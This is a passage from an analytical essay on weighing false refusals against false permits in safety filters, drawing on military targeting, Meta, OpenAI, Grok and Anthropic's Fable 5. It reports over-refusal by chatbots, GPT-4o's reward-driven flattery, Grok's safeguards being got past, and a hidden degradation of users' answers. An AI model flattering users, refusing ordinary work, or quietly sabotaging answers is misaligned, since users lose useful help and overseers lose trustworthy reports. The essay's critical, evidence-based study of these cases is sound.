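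If the 10% error rate is right and applied to the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people were wrongly marked. That rate was an average, and people who scored just above the cutoff were presumably wrongly marked more often. Abraham's sources said that the list grew or shrank with the definition of an operative. When commanders used a broad definition, the system marked police officers and civil defense workers.

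The limit on civilian deaths probably mattered even more than Lavender's error rate. In 100 strikes on junior fighters, a 10% error rate means ten mistaken targets, while a limit of 15 civilians per strike permits up to 1,500 other deaths. Even if Lavender had identified every target correctly, the rules would still have permitted those deaths. Anyone who reviews a targeting system only for how well it identifies people will miss most of the danger.

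### The American changes in 2025

According to NPR (2026), staff at the offices the Pentagon moved to close in early 2025 helped commanders check that targets were military, drew up no-strike lists that included schools and religious sites, and suggested smaller weapons. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) reports that the cuts shrank these teams by roughly 90%, to fewer than 20 people. The team at Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, went from ten people to one.

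Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also dismissed the top lawyers of the Army and the Air Force in February 2025. In a speech to senior officers that September, he promised an end to "stupid rules of engagement" and more authority for the people fighting. He didn't say which rules had caused which failures, or how many soldiers had died because of them. Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, later accused him of a "callous disregard" for such rules and for civilian life, Common Dreams reported. A reviewer can't check a general complaint about rules, though Hegseth may be right that some were bad, as the laminated card in Afghanistan was. The civilian-harm teams, moreover, had no power to veto a strike.

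### The school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026) has recorded at least 157 deaths, the vast majority of them children. Iranian state media have given higher figures.

Hegseth said at a briefing that a general from outside Central Command would investigate the strike and that the US never targets civilians, according to Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* (2026). The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported in October that officials meant to wait until after the elections at the earliest to release the findings, and no release had been reported by December 5. Most of what follows therefore comes from unnamed officials, and the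 full report could change it.

The school stood on land that was once part of a base belonging to the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a powerful branch of Iran's military. By 2017 walls and separate entrances separated the school from the base, the Los Angeles Times reports, and a satellite image from 2018 shows painted walls and a soccer pitch. American target records still listed the site as a Guard facility. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that officers at Central Command had worked out the coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency. People familiar with the strike told The Washington Post (2026) that officials had mistaken the building for an arms depot, and that its place on the target list had at first caused some confusion.

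AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* describes a September report in which experts working for the UN Human Rights Council concluded that the missiles had hit their intended point of impact, the school building. The experts found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. The White House and the State Department rejected the report.

A protected-site check failed because the process for recognizing such sites treated a school as part of a base. The published accounts don't establish whether anyone put the school on a no-strike list, but if the database listed it as a Guard facility, probably nobody did. There were several chances to correct the mistake.

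In 2019, an intelligence analyst recorded the changes at the site. The Decoder reports that the analyst's tool had no link to the official target database, a system from the 1980s that still depends heavily on manual entry. Staff reviewed the building several times afterward, but nobody updated the database. Its replacement is years behind schedule.

Commanders also had warnings that the information was old. Zachary Cohen of CNN writes in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that senior officers bypassed these warnings and approved the strikes. Two sources attributed this to "expediency", because the officers were rushing to provide targets at the start of the war. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), the alerts were part of the Pentagon's own target-development software.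 If so, that part of the system worked and people overrode it.

Nobody from the civilian-harm teams reviewed the site. The Los Angeles Times attributes this partly to the staff cuts and partly to a decision to leave the teams out of the planning. Such reviews had become routine but were not mandatory. A former Pentagon official quoted in Ynet's *Outdated intel likely led US to carry out deadly strike* thought the cuts and the new emphasis on combat effectiveness may have led to the strike. A reviewer who looked at a recent commercial satellite image would have had a fair chance of noticing a soccer pitch. But earlier reviewers had not corrected the record, and the officials who investigated the strike don't claim that another review would certainly have caught the error.

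### How much of it was AI?

Central Command planned the strikes with Maven, Palantir's targeting software, which combines more than 150 data sources. In past wars, staff had taken hours to prepare a list of proposed targets. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that Maven cut much of this work to minutes, and that some personnel relied on it too much. These personnel expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, for reasons that are still unclear.

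Palantir says it isn't responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there is no evidence its software caused the strike. But after the strike, it added a feature that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work said the feature had already caught some anomalies. This suggests staff had been counting on a check that Maven did not yet perform.

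The mistake was years older than the war and came from a record that people had failed to correct, not from a model misreading an image. Commanders then reportedly waived the warning about the record's age. AI probably contributed by making it possible to process so many targets so quickly, and by giving some staff the impression that a machine had checked them. "AI bombed a school" is therefore a poor summary, although the investigators do list over-reliance on AI among the causes.

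The two anonymous accounts also aren't fully consistent. If senior officers received explicit warnings about old data, Maven's failure to flag it matters less. Perhaps the warnings appeared in one program while the staff who built the lists were looking at another. The unpublished report may clear this up.

Arkin's governor would probably have allowed the strike as well, because it can only apply its prohibitions to the data it has. With the same database, it would have found a military target listed at those coordinates. A higher τ wouldn't have helped if the certainty figure didn't reflect the age of the record.

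A designer could make that figure decline with time. Suppose 1% of military sites pass into civilian use each year. A record that was certain when someone last checked it is 99% reliable after one year, about 95% after five and about 90% after ten. With τ at 0.95, the governor would block any strike that relied on a record more than about five years old until someone rechecked it. The 1% is invented, but a military could estimate the real rate by re-examining a random sample of old entries.

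The planners had a real reason to hurry through more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, because they wanted to paralyze Iran's military before it could respond. But the building wasn't going to move, and leaving out one site with an old record, or striking it a day later, would have made very little difference with a list that long. It was certainly feasible to check a recent satellite image first. Human Rights Watch argued in *Iran* (2026) that the use of outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions, which the laws of war require.

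The military has also been slow to learn from the strike. Cohen reports that by early July nobody had ordered the broad intelligence review that normally follows a notable strike, and that Central Command had restricted access to interviews with those involved. Those interviews could have helped commanders who were still choosing targets in Iran. A US official replied that the separate investigation was meant to replace the usual review.

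### Questions for a reviewer

A reviewer should first ask for a list of failed missions, with the date of each, what the veto blocked and what happened next. Ganjgal would belong on the list, and the house where the soldier died might too. Refusal rates on soldiers' questions to a chatbot would not, because they don't show that any mission suffered.

Suppose a brigade's governor blocks 40 shots in three months and its commander asks for a lower τ. Reviewers manage to trace all 40 targets and find 28 fighters and 12 civilians. Four of the fighters later attacked the brigade. A τ low enough to release every shot would have prevented those four attacks, and the robot would have shot 12 civilians. The commander may still think the 28 false vetoes are too many, but whoever judges the request can now weigh the four attacks against the 12 civilians.

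The next question is whether better identification would have solved the problem. If three of the four attackers escaped because the governor's map showed a clinic that had closed, correcting the map would have allowed those three shots and still blocked all 12 at civilians. A second drone, a longer look, a smaller weapon or an inert bomb might deal with other cases. If lower-ranking officers have added restrictions that the rule doesn't contain, the remedy is to remove them. A lower threshold makes sense only for the cases these fixes don't solve, and only if the remaining false vetoes do more harm than the additional false permits would. The most likely such case is troops under fire who can't wait for a better picture.

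Finally, the reviewer should ask where the change applies and when it ends. A unit taking fire from one valley may need a different setting there tonight, but this doesn't justify the same setting for a whole country until further notice. The order should expire automatically, within days if it allows more civilian deaths, unless someone outside the chain of command renews it. Israel tightened its limits again in early November 2023, when, according to the New York Times, officers began to need special permission to endanger more than ten civilians in a strike on a low-ranking fighter who posed no immediate threat to troops. By then the looser rule had been in force for about four weeks, and Gaza's health ministry, which doesn't separate fighters from civilians, had counted more than 9,000 dead.

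## Judging commercial requests for looser filters

Like commanders, people who sell AI products mostly see how a filter hinders them. When they ask for a looser one, usually no outside body has to approve the change.

A company can cut its refusals in three ways:

- **Better detection.** The filter gets better at telling harmless requests from harmful ones. Both error rates should fall on the same labeled cases.
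- **A narrower definition of harm.** The company allows something it used to forbid. No measurement can show that this is right, so it needs an argument about why the thing is acceptable.
- **Greater tolerance of risk.** The rules and the detector stay the same, but the company blocks only at a higher level of estimated risk, or launches with less testing. It needs an estimate of the extra false permits and a cost ratio that someone is willing to defend.

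All three reduce complaints, and a user who gets an answer instead of a refusal can't tell which one happened.

### How the pressure arrives

Complaints are good evidence that particular false vetoes exist, but poor evidence that a filter is too strict overall, because someone who gets dangerous help has no reason to complain.

Competition makes the complaints more urgent, because users can switch chatbots in a minute. In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, which covers catastrophic risks, to let it relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, acknowledge the relaxation publicly, and judge that it didn't meaningfully add to the danger. The policy has some merit, since refusing to explain a technique prevents little harm if a rival's model explains it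 to anyone who asks. But this is true only if the rival's model is just as helpful and easy to get. And if every company relaxes its requirements whenever another does, they will all end up with the standards of the least careful one.

Pursuing engagement can loosen a model even when nobody decides to loosen it. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and withdrew the update within days because it flattered users and endorsed bad ideas. OpenAI traced this partly to a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened the main reward that kept flattery in check. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because its standard tests and a trial with users looked good.

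A fixed release date leaves less time for testing, so testers find fewer false permits. In their lawsuit against OpenAI, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, allege that chief executive Sam Altman moved up GPT-4o's launch deadline to compete with Google, which "made proper safety testing impossible" (Los Angeles Times, 2025).

### The early refusals

Most of the refusals that users mocked in 2023 protected nobody. Llama 2, which refused 38% of XSTest's safe questions, was the model best known for them. When Meta released Llama 3 in April 2024, it said that changes in training had substantially reduced false refusals. By then, some users had already retrained Llama 2, whose weights were public, to refuse almost nothing and had shared these "uncensored" versions.

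Anthropic's Claude 2.1, from November 2023, refused to tell a programmer how to "kill" a process, meaning to stop a running program. Anthropic admitted in March 2024 that its earlier models had often refused unnecessarily because they understood context poorly. It reported that Claude 3 Opus wrongly refused 9% of XSTest's safe questions, compared with 35.1% for Claude 2.1. The drop probably came from better detection, because Anthropic had never meant to forbid killing a process. But a score on safe questions doesn't measure whether harmful requests got through more often.

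In February 2024, users found that Google's Gemini drew people of color as Nazi-era German soldiers, and Google paused the model's generation of images of people. Prabhakar Raghavan, the senior vice president responsible, said Google had tuned the system to show a range of people but had not accounted for prompts where that was clearly wrong. He also said the model had become "way more cautious than we intended" over time and refused harmless prompts. Apparently nobody at Google had chosen that level of caution, so loosening the model would only have restored what the company had wanted.

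Several of the changes that companies made in 2025 and 2026 were different, because they permitted things the companies had previously meant to stop.

### Meta raises its threshold

The best figures on deliberately raising a filter's threshold come from filters that check people's posts rather than a chatbot's answers. In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, announced that the filters on Facebook and Instagram would focus on illegal material and severe violations. For lesser violations, Meta would wait for someone to report a post. It would also require much higher confidence before a filter removed anything. Zuckerberg said the filters made too many mistakes, and conceded that Meta would "catch less bad stuff". He also cited the recent elections as a cultural turning point toward free speech.

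The complaint about mistakes was justified. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) estimated that one or two of every ten removals in December 2024 may have been wrong, when the company was removing millions of items a day. The EFF, a civil liberties group, welcomed the admission and noted reports that Meta had heavily censored LGBTQ+ content by mistake. It hoped the looser moderation would apply to all users, not only to those discussing topics that were politically contentious in the United States.

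Meta has since published figures on both errors. The right-hand column shows the share of all Facebook views that went to violent and graphic content that broke the rules.

| Period | Mistaken removals | Violent content, share of views |
|---|---|---|
| **Late 2024** | 10–20% of removals | 0.06–0.07% |
| **Early 2025** | US mistakes down by half | about 0.09% |
| **Mid-2025** | US mistakes down by more than 75% | rose again |
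| **Third quarter of 2025** | worldwide, under 10% of removals on Facebook and under 13% on Instagram | 0.19–0.20% |
| **Fourth quarter of 2025** | little change, apart from a brief bug | 0.15–0.16% |
| **Second quarter of 2026** | worldwide, about 9% of removals on Facebook and 8% on Instagram | 0.20–0.21% |

Violent content therefore roughly tripled. Someone who looks at 300 posts a day would now see a violent one every day and a half on average, instead of every five days. The looser filters explain only part of this. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) attributes that quarter's rise to the company's changes to reduce mistakes. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) attributes the next rise largely to new training for the reviewers who label the samples. The fall at the end of the year followed adjustments to the detection software, according to Meta's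 *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), and the company attributes the latest rise to real-world events. Nobody outside Meta can check how much each cause contributed.

The fall in mistakes is also less impressive than it looks, because a company that removes half as many posts with the same error rate makes half as many mistakes. EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* reports that Meta took down 3.4 million posts for hateful conduct in the first quarter of 2025, down from 7.4 million a year earlier. Even if a fifth of the 2024 removals were mistakes and none of the 2025 ones were, correct removals would have dropped from 5.9 million to 3.4 million.

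Some of those posts no longer broke any rule, because Meta had narrowed its definition of hateful conduct in the same month. The new rules let users call gay people mentally ill, for example. Posts that the new rules permit don't count as missed violations, so Meta's hate speech figures could stay flat while people saw more of what the old rules banned.

Detection improved as well. Meta gave some classifiers additional signals in early 2025, and it later used language models to find nudity that its filters had missed. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) shows nudity falling from 0.10–0.11% of Facebook views to 0.07–0.08% in six months, while about 91% of removals were correct. But the 91% figure does not measure how much the filters missed, because a filter that removed only one obviously illegal post a day would score 100%.

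Raising the threshold was defensible for minor insults. If Meta removes a post only when it is 80% sure the post is an insult (an invented figure), it is treating a wrongful removal as four times as bad as an insult left up. Many people would accept that ratio for insults, but it would be terrible for child abuse. Meta kept searching for severe violations and hiding bullying from teenagers.

### Meta's rules for its chatbots

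Meta's rules for what its own chatbots could say were very different. Reuters obtained an internal document of more than 200 pages called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards" and reported on it in August 2025. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved it, according to Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*. The standards, meant for the people who build and train the chatbots, allowed "romantic or sensual" conversation with a child but forbade describing children under 13 as sexually desirable.

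The rules also let a chatbot write a paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people. It could make false claims about a living person if it added a disclaimer. Evelyn Douek of Stanford Law School pointed out that generating such material puts a company in a different position from letting a user post it. Meta can't defend these rules with the argument it made for its post filters, because no user's speech was at stake.

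Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. It removed the passages about children after Reuters asked about them, and a spokesman called them erroneous and inconsistent with company policy. Meta left other passages Reuters had flagged unchanged and would not share the new version. Senator Markey's office objected that Meta had not revised the standards until a reporter exposed them. Two weeks later, Meta was training its chatbots to avoid romantic conversations and discussions of self-harm with teenagers, according to The Decoder (2025).

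It is hard to accept that the rules were "erroneous" when several departments had signed them, but the document doesn't show why they wrote them. In April 2025 the Wall Street Journal had reported that Zuckerberg had pushed staff to make the chatbots more engaging by loosening their limits, which Meta denied. New Mexico, which is suing Meta over child safety, made a similar allegation in court in January 2026. DZRH reports that messages in the state's filing show safety staff objecting to romantic scenarios between adults and minors. One employee wrote that they had pushed hard for parental controls that could turn the chatbots off, but that managers had refused, citing a decision by Zuckerberg. Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg was initially opposed to parental controls for AI chatbots* adds that, according to the same messages, he opposed explicit conversations with minors.

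The documents New Mexico cited include nothing Zuckerberg wrote himself, and Meta says the state picked them selectively. The leak shows what the rules allowed, but claims about who wanted them that way and whether earlier rules were stricter are still allegations.

### OpenAI's rules on suicide

OpenAI publishes its rules for how its models should behave in a document called the Model Spec. Two versions of it are central to the Raine case. Adam Raine died in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT, and his parents sued that August. In October their lawyers added a more serious charge. Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint* alleges that OpenAI twice weakened its suicide safeguards before his death to keep users engaged:

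- From 2022, OpenAI's guidelines told the model to refuse self-harm content with a phrase such as "I can't answer that".
- In May 2024, five days before GPT-4o's launch, new rules told it to help such users feel heard and not to change or quit the conversation.
- In February 2025, OpenAI took self-harm off its list of disallowed content and put it in a section about taking extra care in risky situations.

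The published documents support part of this. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2024) tells the model not to quit the conversation, and OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) strengthens this to "never". Self-harm also appears under the heading about extra care. But both versions state that the assistant "must not encourage or enable self-harm", and in the 2025 version neither users nor developers can override that rule. Its sample answer to a question about suicide methods refuses and offers a crisis line. The family's lawyers claimed in a press release, *News Alert* (2025), that OpenAI had downgraded the ban to merely taking care, but the ban remained in the published text.

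The starting point is also disputable. As the complaint quotes it, the 2022 guideline covered content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" self-harm, which doesn't necessarily include a reply to someone who says he feels suicidal. OpenAI wrote in August 2025 that since early 2023 it had trained its models to withhold self-harm instructions and respond with empathy. OpenAI also labeled the May 2024 document a first draft that it had not yet used in that form, so its date alone doesn't prove what GPT-4o had learned.

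A reasonable argument for staying in the conversation is that a bare refusal can leave a suicidal person more alone. But a model that keeps talking has more chances to give an answer it should have withheld, so its remaining safeguards have to work in long conversations. GPT-4o's safeguards apparently did not. According to OpenAI figures cited in the complaint, GPT-4o handled requests for self-harm instructions correctly 100% of the time in single-prompt tests and 73.5% of the time in multi-turn tests. On the day the family sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable as a conversation grew longer.

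The complaint also says that OpenAI's moderation software scored Adam's messages for risk. It flagged 377 of them for self-harm, 181 with a score above 50% and 23 above 90%, but no flag ever stopped a conversation. If these numbers are right, a stricter threshold would not have helped, because nobody had set the software to block conversations based on the score. The detector also had serious gaps, since it scored a photograph from his last night at 0%.

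The family's evidence that the February change affected Adam is weaker. His use rose from a few dozen chats a day in January to about 300 in April, and the share containing self-harm language rose from 1.6% to 17%. A deepening crisis would produce the same pattern even without a rule change.

OpenAI replied in court in November 2025 that his death "was not caused by ChatGPT", Claims Journal (2025) reports. The company said that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it of suicidal thoughts going back years before he used it. It also argued that he had broken its terms of service, allegedly because of his age and the subject he discussed, according to Asianet Newsable. The count of more than 100 may be accurate and still not answer the main allegation, because a model can recommend a crisis line and then, many messages later, provide something dangerous.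 OpenAI had described this failure in August.

No verdict in the Raine case had been reported by December 5, 2026. In April 2026 a federal judge let a related suit over a murder-suicide continue, but the ruling concerned overlap with a state court case, not whether OpenAI was at fault (Legal Newsline, *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*).

States have now joined families in suing OpenAI. Florida sued in June 2026, and eight more state attorneys general followed on October 14, as Tech Policy Press reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. The eight allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, and that it encouraged delusions and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections". On October 16, Tech Justice Law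 (2026) announced three more private suits, one of them over the death of a 15-year-old. No court has yet tested any of these claims at trial. The lawsuits could still help people judge the filters, because a lawsuit can force a company to produce its internal test results and messages.

OpenAI has meanwhile tightened its rules for teenagers, adding principles in December 2025 for users under 18 that cover self-harm, romantic role-play and other subjects. It has also tried to improve detection. OpenAI says short summaries now carry safety-related facts from one conversation into later ones, so that the model can recognize a risky request that looks harmless by itself.

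### The promise to relax ChatGPT

On October 14, 2025, a week before the Raines' lawyers filed the amended complaint, Altman announced on X that OpenAI would relax ChatGPT's restrictions. He wrote that the company had made ChatGPT fairly restrictive out of caution about mental health, but that this made it less useful and enjoyable for many people without mental health problems. He said OpenAI had now mitigated the serious issues and would allow erotica for verified adults from December. After criticism, he added that OpenAI was not the "moral police of the world" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’*).

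One of Altman's two arguments was that better safeguards had made the old caution unnecessary, which a test could confirm or refute. Later that month, OpenAI reported that an updated GPT-5 gave the desired kind of answer in 91% of a set of deliberately difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77%. That is a real improvement, but calling the problem "mitigated" is generous when 9% of the answers still failed.

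The other argument was that erotica is not harmful to adults who want it. OpenAI had been moving that way since February, when it presented the new Model Spec as a commitment to intellectual freedom "without arbitrary restrictions", in an update to OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024). The 2024 rules had banned erotica, and the 2025 rules allowed it, along with gore, in some contexts, as Mowshowitz (2025), in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, noted. Someone can accept this argument and still worry about the age check. If ten million teenagers use a chatbot and the check mistakes 5% of them for adults, half a million get in. (Both numbers are invented.)

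OpenAI missed its December date for adult mode and delayed it again in March 2026, saying that it had higher priorities and needed more time to get the experience right, TechRadar's *ChatGPT has delayed the roll out of its adult mode again* reported. Later that month it shelved the feature indefinitely. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) attributes this to opposition from all three groups. OpenAI said it wanted to study the effects of explicit chats and emotional attachment first, according to Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026). It would have been better to do that research before promising a date. Commercial pressure doesn't always favor loosening, since some of OpenAI's investors wanted the stricter rule.

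### Grok's images

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had long marketed its chatbot Grok as less restricted than its rivals. TechSpot mentions its "Spicy" mode as the feature that ChatGPT lacked. In late December 2025 X, the social network that xAI owns, gave users an easy way to have Grok edit pictures other people had posted. Within days, users were having it put women, and in some cases children, into bikinis or transparent clothing without their consent.

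The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, sampled 20,000 of Grok's images and estimated that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualized images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The total included adults in swimwear, and the group could not check who had consented, so the number of abusive images was lower than 3 million but still very large.

The public doesn't know whether anyone at xAI loosened a filter shortly beforehand. CNN reported, citing an unnamed source, that Musk had been unhappy about "over-censoring" and had resisted guardrails, and that several members of a small safety team had recently left. But a company can cause many more false permits without changing its filter. If a filter misses 5% of abusive image requests, 50 out of 1,000 get through. If a new button on everyone's photographs brings in a million such requests, 50,000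 get through at the same threshold.

X responded on January 9 by limiting image generation in public replies to paying subscribers. The British prime minister's office said this turned the creation of unlawful images into a premium service. The criticism was fair, because a user's subscription doesn't show that the person in the picture consented. On January 14 X said it would stop letting any user, including subscribers, use Grok to edit photographs of real people to show them in revealing clothing. It also said it would block users from generating such images in countries where they are illegal. British, European and Californian authorities opened investigations that month, and Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok.

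The new restrictions worked poorly at first. Reuters reporters tested them by uploading pictures of themselves and colleagues, often telling Grok that the person pictured had not consented. In the first round, Grok produced sexualized images for 45 of 55 requests. Rival chatbots refused the same requests, so blocking them was clearly possible.

### What kind of loosening, and who found out

| Change | Kind of loosening | How the public learned of it |
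|---|---|---|
| **Llama 3 and Claude 3 refuse less** | Mostly better detection | The companies announced it |
| **Meta's post filters** | Mostly greater tolerance of risk, with some of the other two | Zuckerberg announced it |
| **Meta's chatbot standards** | A very narrow definition of harm | A leak |
| **ChatGPT erotica** | A narrower definition of harm | OpenAI published the rule and announced the feature |
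| **OpenAI's self-harm rules** | Disputed | OpenAI published them, and lawyers drew attention to them |
| **GPT-4o's shortened testing (alleged)** | Greater tolerance of risk | Press reports and a lawsuit |
| **Grok's image editing** | Apparently greater tolerance of risk | Victims and other users saw the images |

Companies mostly announced the changes they could describe as fewer mistakes or more freedom. Meta's post filters are partly an exception, because Zuckerberg admitted they would miss more harmful posts. No company announced that it would shorten its safety tests or let chatbots flirt with children. Outsiders learned of such changes, where they happened, from leaks, lawsuits or the harm itself, so the list is probably missing some of the worst cases.

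OpenAI published both the 2024 and 2025 versions of its self-harm rules, but the change drew little public attention until the Raine family's lawyers put it in a complaint. Comparing versions matters more now, because OpenAI has said it won't write a blog post for every update. Publishing the rules was still much better than keeping them private, as Meta did with its chatbot standards until somebody leaked them. Outsiders can check the Raines' allegation against OpenAI's text and find it partly right.

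A single announcement can also mix the three kinds, as Altman's did, and the argument for the safest part then seems to justify the rest. A reviewer can separate them by reading the refusals behind a request. Suppose a sales team brings 200 complaints. In 140 of them, the filter misread a harmless question, which calls for better detection. In another 45, users wanted something the rules forbid, such as erotica, and someone accountable has to decide whether the rule is right. In the last 15, nobody can tell from the text whether the user meant harm. A looser threshold is relevant only to those 15, and the complaints aren't enough to decide whether to adopt one, because they don't show how many people would misuse the same answers.

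## Changing a threshold and checking the result

After sorting through the complaints, a reviewer may conclude that a threshold should move. Nobody can know in advance exactly what a looser filter will let through, so the company needs a plan for checking the results and a way to reverse the change. Airlines have long had such a plan for flying with broken equipment. The space shuttle program is a well-known case of allowing too many exceptions.

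### Flying with a known fault

Airliners often take off with something broken. For each type of aircraft, a regulator approves a master list of equipment the aircraft can fly without. Each airline then writes its own *minimum equipment list*, which can be stricter than the master list but not looser. Each entry gives the part, the conditions for flying without it and the repair deadline. With a broken weather radar, for instance, a crew may typically leave only if the forecast shows no thunderstorms along the route. In the United States the deadline is usually three, ten or 120 days, depending on the part. After that the aircraft stays on the ground unless the airline qualifies for an extension. Any safety-related equipment not on the list must work, and the captain can refuse an aircraft that the list allows.

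One weakness of the method is that a permitted fault can be a symptom of a more dangerous one. In Madrid in August 2008, mechanics found that a temperature probe on a Spanair jet was heating up on the ground, which it should do only in flight. They disconnected the probe's heater because the list allowed the jet to fly without it. The crew then tried to take off without extending the flaps, the alarm that should have warned them did not sound, and 154 people died. The same relay served the heater and the alarm, and investigators thought it might have failed but could not prove it.

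### How exceptions become the standard

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). Rubber rings sealed the joints in the shuttle's booster rockets, and the designers had assumed that hot gas would never damage them. Hot gas damaged a ring on the second flight, in 1981. Engineers analyzed the damage and concluded that the ring had thickness to spare, and the flights continued. Some later flights came back with worse damage, and each safe return made the damage seem more acceptable. In 1985 a NASA manager placed a formal constraint on launches because of the seals, then waived it for each of the next six flights. On January 28, 1986, after an unusually cold night, a seal failed and seven astronauts died.

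Vaughan called this the *normalization of deviance*. Engineers and managers compared new damage with what earlier flights had survived instead of with the original design, so they drifted far from the design without feeling that they had broken a rule. In her account, the pressure to launch worked mostly by shaping what people saw as normal, and she rejected the popular explanation that managers knowingly risked lives to keep to a schedule.

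A filter can drift in the same way. If each of five updates lets through 20% more harmful requests than the version before, the fifth lets through about two and a half times as many as the original (1.2⁵ ≈ 2.5). A year without a known incident is weaker evidence for a filter than a safe flight was for the seals. NASA could take the boosters apart afterward and measure the damage, but most false permits leave nothing to inspect.

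### Six steps

A procedure that borrows from both histories could look like this.

1. State the reason in a form that could prove false. "Users are unhappy" can't fail a test, but "at least half of our blocks on lab-result questions are mistakes" can. Say also whether the change is better detection, a narrower definition of harm, or greater tolerance of risk.
2. Choose the test cases before anyone builds the new filter, and have experts label them harmless or harmful. Include disguised requests. Keep some cases hidden from the builders, who might otherwise tune the filter to them.
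3. Measure both error rates for the old and new filters on the same cases. Include the original filter in the comparison as well, or a series of small steps will go unnoticed.
4. Release the change to a small share of traffic first, or on a less capable model.
5. Before the release, decide what result will reverse the change and who can order the reversal. Keep the old filter ready to run.
6. Set a date on which the old setting returns unless someone who didn't ask for the change renews it on new evidence.

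An expiry date makes little sense for a change that only improves a filter's detection, because reverting to the old filter would increase both over-blocking and under-blocking. That change needs a retest date instead. Expiry dates suit changes in the rules or in the tolerance for risk, as well as emergency tightenings, which can easily outlast the emergency.

During a staged release, the company can run the old filter silently beside the new one. This makes new false permits much easier to find than false permits in general, because they can only be among the requests that the old filter would block and the new one allows. Suppose the old filter would block 5,000 biology requests in a trial week, and the new one blocks 750 of those. Reviewers then have to search only the other 4,250 for new false permits, instead of a million allowed requests.

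If reviewers read 1,000 of the 4,250 requests and find nothing harmful, up to 0.3% of the unread ones, or about ten, could still be harmful. At a cost ratio of 600, ten new false permits would outweigh all the false vetoes the change removed. If they read 2,000 and still find nothing, the unread ones could contain three or four harmful requests, and the change is worth making. Reviewers can't learn from the trial how attackers will behave once they know the filter has changed, so the company also needs a reversal condition.

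### Fable 5's first three days

Anthropic's handling of Claude Fable 5 is the best-documented recent case of a company tightening and loosening the same filters. In April 2026, the company released Claude Mythos Preview, its first model of this class, only to selected defenders because Anthropic did not yet have safeguards strong enough for a public release. It released Fable 5 to the public on June 9.

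Anthropic said it wanted to release the model as soon as it safely could, "even at the cost of overly broad safeguards", and promised to reduce false vetoes afterward. The hurry to launch led to over-blocking at first.

The launch evidence on false permits was fairly good. Outside bounty hunters spent more than 1,000 hours on the classifiers without finding a universal jailbreak. An outside partner sent harmful requests about cyberattacks, some combined with one of 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and Fable complied with none of the requests. The evidence on false vetoes was weaker because the classifiers' trigger rate, under 5% of sessions, includes correct blocks.

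Security researchers complained almost at once. Bai (2026), in *I guardrails di Claude Fable 5 fanno scattare falsi positivi*, quotes Valentina Palmiotti of IBM, who found that the model refused even to read a blog post. Matt Suiche, another researcher, thought the filter was reacting to keywords. Andrej Karpathy, who had joined Anthropic the month before, conceded that the guardrails were a little too reactive at launch.

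The plan to weaken answers about language-model development without telling users caused even more anger. According to Understanding AI, Anthropic had disclosed the plan on page 13 of the system card (the technical report that accompanies a model). The company estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* accepted that the company had every right to use the frustrating but visible filters, and called the hidden one the damaging part.

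Anthropic gave in on June 10. It explained that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, whereas a hidden one can aim at a narrow target and make very few mistakes (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*). In a post reproduced in *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*, Anthropic's developer account warned that visibility would mean more false vetoes until the classifiers improved. The company apologized for making the wrong trade-off.

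Switching was right, but the greater honesty came with additional blocks for some users. The June 11 changelog entry in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 records that the description of this safeguard had changed, so later readers can at least see that there was an earlier version.

### Withdrawn and restored

On June 12 the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after learning of a report that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards. The order required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using the models. The company couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. For almost three weeks, the suspension had the same effect as a false veto on every legitimate request to Fable.

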